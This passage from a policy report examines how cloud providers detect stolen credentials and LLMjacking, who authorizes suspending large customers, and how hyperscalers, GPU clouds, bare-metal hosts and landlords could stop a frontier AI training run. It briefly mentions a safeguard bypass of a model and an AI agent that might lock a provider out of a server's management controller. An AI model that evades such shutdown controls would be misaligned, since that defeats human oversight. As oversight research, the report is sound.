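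Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026), a retest of leaked keys, gives the critics some support. Of the 7,590 ordinary users whose leaked keys still worked, 929 were under quarantine. Among these, 112 had the original version of the quarantine policy, which AWS stopped applying in 2023, so their owners had ignored the warning for at least three years. Most of the accounts behind leaked keys are nearly idle, though. Among the accounts whose July 2026 bill Truffle could read, the median was three cents, although nine had spent more than $10,000.

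The policy also can't cover the root user, because AWS lets customers attach it only to users, groups and roles. About one in six of the 64,024 leaked keys that Truffle has verified since 2022 was a root key.

Many Azure customers buy through a Microsoft partner, which handles their billing. According to Microsoft's *Online transaction risk management guide*, when Microsoft sees activity that poses an immediate risk, it notifies the partner and may disable the subscription at once. The partner must investigate and, if it finds fraud, suspend the customer's other subscriptions.

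### How fast thieves and providers act

Researchers leak keys on purpose to measure how quickly thieves use them. Codatus, a company that plans to sell monitoring software, put working AWS keys in 75 private GitHub repositories and made each one public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours (*Who's watching private repos turn public?*, 2026). The first outsider used a key after 6 minutes. GitHub reported every key to AWS, even those exposed for only a minute, but AWS took 4.5 to 9 hours to apply its quarantine.

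AWS did much better in an earlier test. Hercz leaked a key on GitHub, and AWS attached the policy and emailed him within minutes, according to FAUN.dev's summary of his *What happens when you leak AWS credentials*. Perhaps GitHub or AWS handles a newly opened repository more slowly than a new change to one that is already public, or perhaps AWS's response time varies.

| Test | First use by an outsider | AWS quarantine |
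|---|---|---|
| Codatus, 75 keys on GitHub | 6 minutes at the fastest | 4.5 to 9 hours |
| Hercz, one key on GitHub | Not reported in the summary | Within minutes |
| Cabra, keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit | 9 minutes at the fastest, 17 on average | Not reported |

The last row comes from an experiment by the security company Entro, which Cabra describes in *LLMjacking in the Wild*. Where a key leaks matters too. In Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live*, outsiders used a decoy AWS key on GitHub 43 times in the first hour, one on GitLab twice, and one on Bitbucket not at all in 48 hours. Truffle also found that AWS keys leaked on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those leaked on the other two sites.

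In the November 2025 campaign, miners were running within 10 minutes of the thieves' first access. If a thief found a key after 6 minutes and needed another 10 to start mining, a quarantine applied after 4.5 hours would come more than four hours after mining began, and it wouldn't stop the miners already running. A quarantine applied within a few minutes could prevent them from launching. Unit 42, a security research team, had to remove AWS's quarantine by hand to see what thieves would do next, which suggests that the policy works well when applied in time.

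Behavioral alarms trigger later still, because the thief must first do something unusual. *Our AWS account got compromised after their outage*, an October 2025 forum post by kinj28, describes thieves starting some 600 machines in three hours before AWS flagged the account. This is one customer's unverified report.

Revocation can be much faster if the owner decides in advance to revoke any leaked credential. Truffle built a check that revoked a leaked GitHub token 12 seconds after publication, and no outsider in its tests was nearly as fast. Owners who use such a check accept that it may sometimes break a working system, a risk AWS is reluctant to take on its customers' behalf.

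### Theft of access to hosted models

A thief who steals access to a hosted AI model can send it requests at the victim's expense without launching any machines. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. In Entro's test, thieves first checked which models the account could use, then made hundreds of attempts to run them, all of which failed because Entro had limited the keys' permissions. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes an organized business that resold stolen access, with about 35,000 attack sessions recorded between December 2025 and January 2026.

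In 2026 many victims were Google customers. According to Truffle Security, Google had used one type of key both to identify projects in public and to authorize private requests, so a key that developers had put on a web page could also give access to Gemini. Google later fixed this. One developer reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours. In The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar*, another said his card was charged $10,138 within minutes, although he had set spending caps.

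A developer's post, *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026), shows that a billing signal can come too late to prevent large charges. The project had been idle since November 2025. On 28 April 2026, a thief used its key to run up about $6,000 in 40 minutes. Google's software suspended the project shortly afterwards, which was quick by the standards of most security work.

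Deleting the key might not have ended the charges immediately. Leon measured a median delay of 16 minutes before deleted Google API keys stopped working, which could have cost up to another $2,400 at $150 a minute.

### Mistakes, appeals and long waits

In June 2018, Google's fraud checks shut down the systems of a company that monitored hundreds of wind turbines and scores of solar plants in eight countries. According to 9to5Google's *Google Cloud establishes new polices to prevent & delay suspensions, increasing support*, the company had no warning and was told to resolve the problem within three business days or Google would delete the project. The customer's complaint spread widely, and on 18 July Google announced policy changes in *Improving our account management policies to better support customers* (2018).

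Google stopped automatically suspending established customers for suspected fraud if they paid offline, for example by invoice. Tech Monitor reported that established customers who paid online would get five days' notice, and that a second person would review everyone else's cases before a suspension. Google also said that the three-day deadline was an error and that its policy allowed 30 days before deletion.

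Those promises covered suspected fraud, and Google can still act without notice on other grounds. According to its FAQ, it may suspend a project immediately if a violation creates an emergency security issue. Railway was suspended automatically in May 2026 despite its size.

Google describes wrongful flags as extremely rare but gives no rate. In the FAQ, Google promises to reply to appeals within two business days, but Google Cloud's newer guidance sets no deadline. The guidance lists what an appeal must contain, including the cause, the steps taken to fix it and whether the behavior was intentional. In *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process*, Google community manager ErikaB (2026) acknowledged in May 2026 that complaints had risen and that waits had reached up to three weeks. Sending a second appeal can push a customer back in the queue.

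Customer reports are anecdotal, and people whose appeals went smoothly rarely post about them. In kvazios's thread, *Project suspended for 14+ days due to "abusive activity consistent with hijacking"*, one user described waiting around 40 days, while another got an account back much sooner. In *Google Suspended SSLMate's Cloud Account Again*, on agwa.name, the founder of SSLMate, a web-certificate company, wrote that Google never told him why it had suspended the account. He could not use his projects until seven hours after he received emails saying they had been reinstated.

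In many of these suspensions, a thief really had taken the key. Google asks the owner for an explanation but withholds the evidence. kvazios couldn't open the billing pages that Google suggested checking, because every page in the project led back to the appeal form. In *What if Gmail went down for 7+ days*, another customer asked for temporary, restricted access to make repairs. That seems reasonable, and Azure already allows something similar by letting the owner of a disabled subscription list and delete resources.

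People who receive many false alarms may also become slow to open later alerts. jonwbstr24 (2025), in *Customer CUSTOMER_NAME notified of anomalous activity in Azure subscription*, complained that Microsoft had told partners about "suspicious or malicious activity" when it only wanted customers to install a security update.

### Why a frontier AI developer does not fit the pattern

The thieves in the November 2025 campaign created 14 groups of machines, some configured to use GPU machines. Each group could grow from 20 machines to 999, for a combined maximum of almost 14,000. In a small company's account, this is plainly abuse. But an AI developer preparing a training run may also request thousands of GPU machines within an hour, run them at full load for weeks and see its bill multiply.

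Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve this. A rule that flags any account adding more than 100 GPU machines in an hour would catch a thief in a small account, but it would also flag a large developer whenever it started a new cluster. A rule that flags growth of more than 10 percent would flag a developer with 4,096 machines less often, but a thief in that account could add about 400 machines, or 3,200 GPUs, without being flagged.

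Providers can also detect miners by checking their connections against lists of known addresses. Nobody has a comparable list for detecting a developer's own model doing something dangerous, and the job would run under valid credentials on machines the developer had ordered. Google's comparison with a project's past behavior would help only if the dangerous job looked different from the developer's ordinary ones.

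Mistaken suspensions waste far more compute at this scale. Leaving 32,768 GPUs idle during a two-business-day wait for an appeal would waste about 1.6 million GPU-hours, and a three-week wait would waste about 16.5 million. Suspending an idle prototype before investigating is sensible, but a provider would want a person to check the alarm before suspending a large training cluster, which would remove most of the speed of an automated response.

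The response to leaked keys carries over better, since a published key is compromised whatever the customer's size. A quarantine would keep a thief from launching machines in the developer's account while the training run continued, provided the run didn't need the same key to read its data. It would not stop the run if the run itself were the problem.

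## Who inside a provider can authorize suspending a major customer

AWS, Google and Microsoft do not publish who must approve the suspension of a large customer, although Google describes in some detail how it controls its engineers' access to powerful commands. Court filings, company statements and press reports about a few disputes provide partial information about who makes the decision.

### The people who take part

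An on-call engineer is usually the first to see a technical alarm and may have the tools to act on it, but probably doesn't know the customer's contract. Security staff deal with hijacked accounts and attacks, while trust and safety staff handle complaints about what customers do with the service. Lawyers interpret contracts, sanctions and court orders. Account managers know whom to phone at the customer and are also responsible for keeping its business. Executives tend to get involved when a decision could cost a lot of money or end up in the news.

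People in these roles can work against each other. In late 2020, some AWS staff were sending the social network Parler examples of violent posts on its service while others were trying to sell it more products.

### Two-person approval and break-glass access

According to Google Cloud, Google denies its staff access to systems by default and grants only temporary access. Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* describes multi-party authorization, which requires an engineer who wants access to a production service to give a business reason and get approval from another authorized person. Google still allows engineers some access because they have to keep the services running.

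*Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes a stricter system, also at Google, that allows only three ways to change anything in production. Automated software can make the change. A person can send a command through a "safe proxy", which checks the command before passing it on. In an emergency, a person can use break-glass access, which skips the usual checks but leaves a record for audit. The talk's slides list the mistakes Google wanted to prevent, such as mistyping a cluster's name, pasting the wrong command or typing in the wrong window. They also consider an engineer who causes an outage on purpose.

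A safe proxy should catch accidents like AWS's 2017 storage outage, in which one employee's wrong input removed too many servers. It could refuse any command that removes more than a set number of servers.

Two-person approval works well for confirming that a command targets the right account. It is much less useful for deciding whether the customer deserves suspension, since the second engineer probably knows no more about the contract than the first. Google doesn't say whether customer suspensions go through these controls. An automated action suspended Railway, so two-person approval may not have applied in that case.

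Break-glass access lets staff bypass normal approval in an emergency, such as when an approver can't be reached at night. A review afterward can discourage abuse, but it can't undo an outage.

### AWS and Parler, November 2020 to January 2021

Parler promised its users very light moderation. Amazon Web Services (2021) wrote in its response to Parler's lawsuit that it first asked Parler about violent posts on 17 November 2020 and sent two examples. It reported more than 100 others over the next seven weeks.

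By contrast, John Matze, then Parler's chief executive, said in *Declaration of John Matze, Jr. in Support of Parler's Motion* (2021) that AWS never suggested before 8 January that Parler was breaking its rules. He said that in November and December AWS representatives were encouraging Parler to adopt Amazon's own database and other services, which would have made it harder to leave. He attached an email of 16 December in which a senior technical account manager mentioned the abuse reports, said AWS understood Parler's concern and added that it was "definitely in this journey with you". The email shows that Parler knew about the reports, but also why it might not have taken them as a threat.

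On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol. AWS spoke to Parler's executives on 8 and 9 January and learned that Parler had a backlog of 26,000 reports of posts that might break its own rules. John Matze, Parler's chief executive, said the reports had piled up in seven hours while Parler's systems struggled with a surge of new users. Later on 9 January, AWS gave notice that it would suspend Parler at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on 10 January.

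Shortly before the deadline, Matze told several AWS staff on a call that Parler would start screening posts with machine learning and might buy Amazon's AI software to do it. By his account, they had already made up their minds. AWS cut Parler off that night, 54 days after its first query and four days after the attack on the Capitol.

AWS had told Parler that it would suspend "all services", but Matze said it left Route 53 running. Route 53 directs visitors to a site's servers, and Matze said it directed attackers to Parler's backup data centers until AWS switched it off the next day. If he is right, AWS missed a service even though it had scheduled the cutoff more than a day in advance.

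Parler asked the US District Court for the Western District of Washington to order AWS to restore its service. In its *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), the court found that the contract probably let AWS suspend a customer in breach immediately. It also called Parler's evidence that AWS had acted to help Twitter "dwindlingly slight". Parler later dropped the federal case, according to the docket on Justia (2021).

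The public filings don't show who at AWS decided to suspend Parler, and the names of the two AWS executives who testified are withheld. One of them said in Amazon Web Services' *Declaration of (Amazon Executive 1) in Opposition to Parler's Motion* (2021) that Parler users had threatened Amazon's drivers, buildings and executives after the suspension notice, and that the executive feared for colleagues' safety. Providers therefore have a good reason not to name the people who can order a suspension, but they could still publish which roles must agree.

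### Microsoft and Nayara Energy, July 2025

On 18 July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft holds 49.13 percent. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's email, Teams messaging and access to its own data.

Reports disagree about when Microsoft cut off Nayara. Sources told Reuters that the cutoff began on Tuesday, 22 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. The Indian news site Rediff (2025), whose company supplied Nayara's replacement email, gives Monday, 28 July. The earlier date is more plausible because the Delhi High Court was already dealing with Nayara's complaint on the 28th. If it is right, Microsoft cut off Nayara four days after the sanctions.

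According to Baxtel, Nayara complained that it got no notice and that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reported that Microsoft restored the services at 10 a.m. on 30 July, before the court's next hearing, and said it was talking to the EU about keeping them running. Nayara had been without them for about eight days.

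According to Thyagarajan, in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, the judge let Nayara withdraw its case because the services were back, so the court never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to cut them off. Nayara still described the result as a court victory.

Microsoft hasn't published who made the decision or why it changed course. Open Magazine's *Who Holds the Kill Switch?* places the decision in a compliance office deep inside the company, which is a reasonable guess. A provider that breaks sanctions may be penalized, so its lawyers have a strong reason to cut the customer off first and investigate afterwards. Microsoft might have avoided the episode by asking the EU before it acted, but nobody can know how long an answer would have taken.

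### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, August to September 2025

Microsoft moved much more slowly in its next big dispute. In May 2025, after employees and others raised concerns, Microsoft (2025) announced that two reviews had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken the company's terms. On 6 August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, gathered through mass surveillance. On 15 August, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

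Smith, Microsoft's president, writes in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not read customers' content in such investigations, so the review relied on Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages. He thanked The Guardian for its reporting, which drew partly on sources with information that Microsoft couldn't access. The evidence supporting the story included records of the ministry's Azure storage consumption in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

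Microsoft told Israeli officials of its findings late in the week before 25 September, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian report in the Irish Examiner. On 25 September, 50 days after the first Guardian story, Smith told employees that Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

By then the recordings had probably been moved. The Guardian's sources said the unit, known as Unit 8200, moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first story. If the whole archive left in a week, a 4-terabyte set of AI model weights could leave at the same speed in about five minutes.

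Microsoft also wouldn't tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from moving the work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, SecurityWeek reported. An Israeli security official said the cutoff would cause no operational damage.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (covered in The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review*, June 2026) is the closest thing to a public account of how such cases move through the company. Lawyers directed the reviews, and Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was within the rules. Microsoft also promised "clearer escalation pathways" between its expert teams and better guidance for employees on when to raise a concern, so presumably some employees had not known where to take one. Staff can now report concerns about how Microsoft's technology is used,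 anonymously if they wish, through a new section of its internal reporting portal.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5, June 2026

The fastest of these cases began with a government order to an AI developer. Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organizations for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards.

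| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon calls US officials about the bypass |
| Friday 12 June, morning | Officials press Anthropic for hours to withdraw the model, by an official's account |
| 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by a company source's account |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a written directive |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |

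The first three entries and the last come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the directive. The cutoff came a little over four and a half hours after the directive. That interval includes both working out how to comply and switching the models off, and Anthropic hasn't published how long each took.

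The two sides disagree about the calls before the directive. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that officials reluctantly used export controls after he refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Other officials called the controls a last resort. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had heard nothing about a national security threat before it got the 90-minute deadline.

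Both accounts could be partly true if the morning calls were about the bypass and officials first called it a national security threat at 1 p.m. Both sides agree that Amodei thought the bypass was too narrow to justify withdrawing the model.

Later tests gave Anthropic some support. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had been shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, told Axios the government's reaction seemed out of proportion to it. These judgments come from the company and someone it chose to consult, but the government eventually let the model return with an improved filter for the behavior Amazon had found.

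### Why a rule about foreigners switched the models off for everyone

The directive barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown.

Anthropic could not apply the rule selectively because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Location would not have established nationality, since a French engineer might be working in Seattle. Checking passports would have taken far longer than the order allowed, so Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

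Cloud platforms also offered Fable 5 to their own customers. Anthropic restored the model on its own website and apps on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls, and promised to bring it back on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible". It gave no date, so customers of those platforms may have waited longer than Anthropic's direct customers. Anthropic hasn't explained who switched the model off on those platforms or how long it took. If the platforms ran the model on their own servers, their staff probably had to help switch it off.

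Mythos 5 returned more gradually. The government first allowed it for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Checking a short list of approved organizations is much easier than checking the nationality of every user.

The order covered access to the models and did not require Anthropic to delete the weights. The case therefore shows how long a developer took to withdraw its own service, but not how long a provider would take to stop one against the developer's wishes.

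### How long each decision took

| Case | What started the clock | Cutoff | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS and Parler | First query about violent posts, 17 November 2020 | Night of 10 January 2021 | 54 days |
| Microsoft and Nayara | EU sanctions, 18 July 2025 | 22 July by the likelier account | 4 days |
| Microsoft and the Israeli unit | Guardian report, 6 August 2025 | Announced 25 September 2025 | Up to 50 days |
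| Anthropic and Fable 5 | Amazon's calls to officials, 11 June 2026 | About 10 p.m. on 12 June 2026 | About a day |

Providers moved faster in the cases where a government had acted than in those where they had to judge the customer's conduct themselves. Four cases are too few to prove a pattern, and all were public disputes. Providers probably handle many others quietly, and perhaps faster.

None of the customers in the first three cases was running a job that did more damage every minute. A provider facing a runaway AI system might skip most of those weeks of discussion. But no published case shows how quickly a provider's executives would agree to stop a frontier developer's training run.

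### Fast authority and slow authority

The argument for letting a few people suspend a customer quickly is that the harm can be done before a careful review ends. Unit 8200 apparently moved its data out while Microsoft was still choosing a law firm. A thief copying model weights would need far less time.

Letting people order suspensions quickly also leads to mistakes, as when Google suspended Railway, and makes their decisions easier to influence. Amazon, which gave the warning about Fable 5, is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells access to its models. Amazon may simply have reported a real risk, but an official with one evening to decide has little chance to check a warning from a company with those interests.

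A slower process gives the customer a chance to respond, as Microsoft gave the Israeli ministry, but it doesn't remove pressure on the provider. Microsoft's employees and investors campaigned for a cutoff for months, and AWS acted against Parler only after the Capitol attack had made posts on the platform a national scandal.

Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, argues that courts and governments are poor checks on security agencies, so technology companies have a responsibility to refuse illegal or abusive surveillance. But he wants them to be extremely cautious about cutting off an agency whose data they hold, and to publish clear policies in advance. If companies cut agencies off often, agencies may stop relying on them.

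Providers could avoid some of this conflict by giving different people authority over different steps. Two on-call engineers could block a customer from launching new machines or sending out large amounts of data, since both restrictions are easy to reverse. Stopping the machines could require approval from a senior person, whom the engineers must be able to reach within minutes at any hour. If they couldn't reach that person, the engineers could use break-glass access to stop the job, and an executive would have to confirm or reverse the decision within the hour.

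If a suspension lasted only an hour, a mistake would be expensive but bearable. Wrongly stopping 32,768 GPUs for that long would waste about 33,000 GPU-hours plus the work done since the last checkpoint, far less than a suspension that lasted through a two-business-day appeal. The provider would also have to keep the machines reserved for the customer during that hour.

### Can a government direct a cloud provider?

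Some governments claim the right to direct or even take over a cloud provider in an emergency. Carnegie Endowment's *Government Intervention in Extremis* found no case of a government using such a power. It cites Australia, where the government proposed in 2020 that it be allowed to intervene directly to protect critical systems from a serious cyberattack. The paper warns that nobody has settled what would trigger an intervention, which agency would carry it out or when it would end. Officials who don't know a provider's systems could also prolong an outage.

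That paper is mostly about restoring a damaged cloud, whereas an order to stop an AI system would shut part of one down. Shutting part of a cloud down is the simpler task if the provider's own staff do it, because they know which account runs the job and the government only has to tell them to stop it.

In the Fable 5 case, the US government got a widely used AI model withdrawn within hours of a written order. According to Nolan, it was the first time the government had used export controls for this purpose. The order went to the developer, and there is no public example of a similar order telling a cloud provider to stop a developer's job. An administration that wanted to issue one might well use the same controls, although a court could disagree.

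Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a law with a clear and fair process. It complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. This is a strong objection, because a company can't propose a narrower fix without knowing what the danger is. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the episode amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", since companies would now be afraid to release a powerful model without White House approval.

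The case also suggests that an order to a cloud provider should identify the customer's accounts and state whether it covers inference, training, stored weights or all three. Providers can act on those distinctions with existing tools. They can't sort a developer's users by nationality, and an order that required it would probably shut down the whole service again.

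## How suspension powers differ among hyperscalers, GPU clouds, bare-metal hosts and colocation landlords

An executive who decides to stop a customer's job needs a contract that permits it and equipment that can do it. Both depend on what the provider sells. A hyperscaler sells access to its own software and machines. A neocloud, such as CoreWeave, Lambda or Nebius, specializes in renting out GPUs, often to a few very large customers. A bare-metal host rents out whole servers without running its own software on them. A colocation landlord rents out space, power and cooling for machines that the tenant owns.

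| What the provider can usually reach | Hyperscaler | Neocloud | Bare-metal host | Colocation landlord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's account | Yes | Yes | Yes | No account that controls the machines |
| A server's on/off switch | Yes | Yes | Yes, by remote control | Only by cutting its power |
| The server's network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the cables the landlord manages |
| Stored model weights | Yes, on its own storage | Yes, on its own storage | Only by wiping or removing the server's disks | No |
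| Power to the hall | Where it runs the building | Where it runs the building | Where it runs the building | Yes |

The categories overlap. Google is a hyperscaler, but it was a tenant in the Dutch data center that overheated in July 2026, and a GPU cloud may rent out bare-metal servers in a building it doesn't own.

### The hyperscalers' standard contracts

AWS's customer agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026, lets AWS suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else, could harm other customers, could expose AWS or a third party to liability, or could be fraudulent. AWS can also suspend a customer for material breach, unpaid bills or bankruptcy. The liability ground is very broad, and a developer whose model was hurting people would probably meet it long before any court ruling.

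Under its terms in the summer of 2025, Google Cloud had to ask a customer who broke its acceptable use policy to fix the problem, and could suspend them only if they had not done so within 24 hours. It could suspend without waiting to protect its services or other customers, or if it suspected that an outsider had got into the account or believed the law required suspension.

The 24 hours protect customers less than they seem to, because Google could also suspend immediately for a breach of its list of restrictions, which includes a ban on violating the acceptable use policy. Read literally, the terms let Google choose immediate suspension for nearly every violation of that policy. The same list bans mining cryptocurrency without permission, so if miners on Railway's platform did trigger Railway's suspension, as TechRadar's account implies, these terms would have entitled Google to act without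 waiting.

This clause has probably changed little since. Google Cloud's list of changes shows an update to the suspension section in October 2025, to cover its Workspace office software, and no others through June 2026. Google revised its terms again on 2 September 2026, changing the wording on payment and termination. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes the old and new versions. Google may now suspend a customer who pays by a slow method, such as a bank transfer, if it reasonably determines that the customer might not pay. It may also end the contract immediately if it reasonably determines that a customer's material breach can't be fixed. Customers still have 30 days to fix other breaches.

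Microsoft makes the most promises about suspension. Its online subscription agreement, last updated in March 2019, limits a suspension to the smallest necessary part of the service and to the time the problem lasts. Microsoft also promises to give notice first unless it reasonably believes it has to act immediately. Its Product Terms, which apply to volume-license customers, repeat that promise in similar words.

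| Situation | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security emergency | Suspension at once, on notice | Suspension at once | Suspension at once if Microsoft believes it necessary |
| Other breach of the usage rules | At once, on notice, if the breach is material | After 24 hours, or at once under the list of restrictions | After reasonable notice |
| Unpaid bill | At once, on notice | At once | After 30 days' notice |
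| Ending the contract over a breach | At once if nobody can fix the problem, otherwise after 30 days | At once if nobody can fix the problem, otherwise after 30 days | 60 days into an unresolved suspension, or after more than two suspensions in 12 months |

Notice requirements barely slow any of these providers down. Google treats a notice as received when it sends the email, and it sends project warnings to the address used to create the project, which may belong to an employee who left years ago. Under Microsoft's Product Terms, a notice counts as given from the date Microsoft makes it available, which can mean posting it in a web portal.

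Google also promises in its terms to tell a suspended customer the reason, if asked, as soon as reasonably possible unless the law forbids it. This seems inconsistent with what happened to SSLMate's founder, who complained that Google never explained why it suspended his account.

### Requests from governments

AWS may end a customer's contract immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". In the same agreement, AWS promises not to disclose a customer's files to a government unless the law or a binding order requires it. An official without a court order therefore could not obtain a developer's model weights from AWS under this contract, but could ask AWS to stop serving the developer, and AWS would be free to agree or refuse.

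Google's equivalent is narrower. Google may terminate immediately if it reasonably believes that continuing the service would break the law or that the customer has violated export controls. The US government used export controls to get Anthropic's Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026. If it used them against a developer's training run on Google Cloud, this clause would give Google a clear contractual basis for ending the service. The nearest provision in Microsoft's Product Terms bans using the service in a way that a law or government order prohibits, and violations can lead to suspension.

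Termination also affects the stored weights. When AWS ends a contract for convenience, it keeps the customer's data for 30 days and lets the customer retrieve it if they have paid their bills. AWS does not promise this when it terminates for cause or at a government's request. Microsoft may delete the data without any retention period if the customer has not fixed the problem within 60 days of a suspension. Before ending a developer's contract over a dangerous model, a provider should therefore decide whether investigators need the weights.

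### What a large customer can negotiate

The published terms are a starting point for small customers but often don't apply to the largest. Google Cloud says its online terms do not apply to a customer who has signed an "offline variant". Even under the online terms, an order form takes precedence over the main agreement, so a developer could accept the standard contract and still get a longer warning period written into its order.

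AWS's agreement excludes any conditions a customer adds through a purchase order or a reply to a tender. A customer that wants its own terms would need a separately negotiated contract.

An AI developer has good reasons to want a negotiated contract. Under the standard terms, AWS and Google can each end the contract without cause on 30 days' notice, while a Google customer's right to leave is subject to any spending it has committed to. A developer that had promised to rent thousands of GPUs for three years would be foolish to accept those terms.

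Compensation for a mistaken suspension is also limited. Google's standard terms exclude lost revenue and cap each side's liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Railway was spending about $2 million a month with Google, so on those terms it could have claimed at most about $24 million, and nothing for sales lost during the outage. AWS accepts no liability for downtime beyond service credits, and it pays no credits for time under suspension.

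These limits make a provider's lawyers less worried about suspending customers quickly. Microsoft goes further and requires customers to design their systems so that an interruption does not endanger anyone, so a hospital that lost its software in a suspension would have trouble blaming Microsoft. Fear of a lawsuit is therefore a weak explanation for slow decisions about customers on standard terms.

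A sensible compromise in a negotiated contract would let the provider keep the right to stop a job immediately in narrowly defined emergencies. In all other cases, the provider would have to give the developer a named contact, a warning and time to respond. Providers sometimes allow more time than they have to, as AWS did with Parler in 2021.

Two developers at the same provider may also have different rights on the same day, depending on the dates of their contracts. AWS's changes to its terms take effect when it posts them, while Google's material changes to its cloud terms normally take effect after 30 days. Microsoft's customers keep the Product Terms they signed up to until they renew.

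### GPU clouds and their largest tenants

Neoclouds sell much of their capacity through long contracts that commit the customer to paying for GPUs whether or not it uses them, often partly in advance. Companies that file such contracts with US securities regulators may redact commercially sensitive terms, so outsiders can rarely compare the suspension clauses.

The finances of these deals affect how willing the provider is to act. Before its stock-market listing in 2025, CoreWeave told investors that Microsoft had accounted for 62 percent of its 2024 revenue. A provider that lost a month of payments from such a customer would lose about 5 percent of its annual revenue. Neoclouds also borrow heavily to buy GPUs, and their lenders rely on the customer's payments for repayment. A hyperscaler with a very broad customer base can absorb a dispute with any one customer much more easily.

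Prepayment also weakens the provider's power to suspend for nonpayment. A customer that has paid for the next six months can't fall behind on those months' bills, so the provider needs another ground for suspension. If it suspends without one, it may have to refund the prepayment.

A neocloud whose main tenant fills a whole hall is technically well placed to stop that tenant's jobs. Its staff know exactly which machines to stop, and cutting the hall's power would not harm other customers.

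The provider that can stop a frontier training run most cleanly may be the one that can least afford to. This is a strong reason to define the grounds for an emergency stop in the contract, before either side knows whether it will need them. A government order would also help a neocloud, which could then tell its lenders that it had no choice.

### Bare metal and the management controller

A bare-metal server runs without the provider's hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines and can pause them or shut them down from outside. The provider therefore can't freeze the job or look inside it, and normally can't log in to the operating system.

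It uses the baseboard management controller instead, a small separate computer on the server's main circuit board with its own network connection. The controller keeps working when the operating system has crashed or the server is off, as long as the board has power. Staff can use it to read the server's temperature and to restart or turn off the server. The operating system can ignore a normal shutdown request, but a forced power-off does not depend on the operating system and has the same effect as holding down the power button.

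A forced power-off takes seconds on one server but longer across a fleet. As an illustration, if the provider's software handles 100 controllers at a time and needs 10 seconds per batch, turning off 4,096 servers would take just under seven minutes. If 1 percent of the controllers failed to respond, about 41 servers would still be running, and someone would have to cut them off another way. A provider could probably go faster by contacting more controllers at once.

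Providers also have to keep customers from taking over the controller. On many servers, an administrator of the main operating system can change the controller's settings unless the provider has blocked this. Without that block, a customer, an intruder or an AI agent with full control of the server might lock the provider out of the controller. Providers normally keep controllers on a private network, and they should also block access to them from the server itself.

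The other tool is network isolation, in which the provider changes its switch settings so that the customer's servers can't reach the internet, the storage systems or one another. Large GPU clusters usually have a fast network that links the GPUs and a slower one for everything else. Cutting the fast one should stall a synchronous training run almost immediately. Cutting only the slower one would take an inference service offline but might leave training running until it next needed to read data or save a checkpoint.

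One advantage of isolating servers instead of powering them off is that the weights and any evidence stay in GPU memory while somebody decides what to do. But the model also stays loaded and may still be computing. A provider worried about theft or an attack on outsiders could isolate the servers first and turn them off later.

### What a colocation landlord can do

A colocation landlord controls power, cooling and physical access. The tenant owns the servers, runs their management controllers and holds every password, so the landlord cannot suspend an account or stop a job through software.

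A colocation landlord can suspend a tenant fastest by opening circuit breakers. Landlords usually know which circuits supply which tenant because they charge for power, so they can cut off one tenant's racks and leave the neighbors running. Staff have to open the breakers on both feeds, and the landlord can then check its meters to confirm that the racks are drawing no power.

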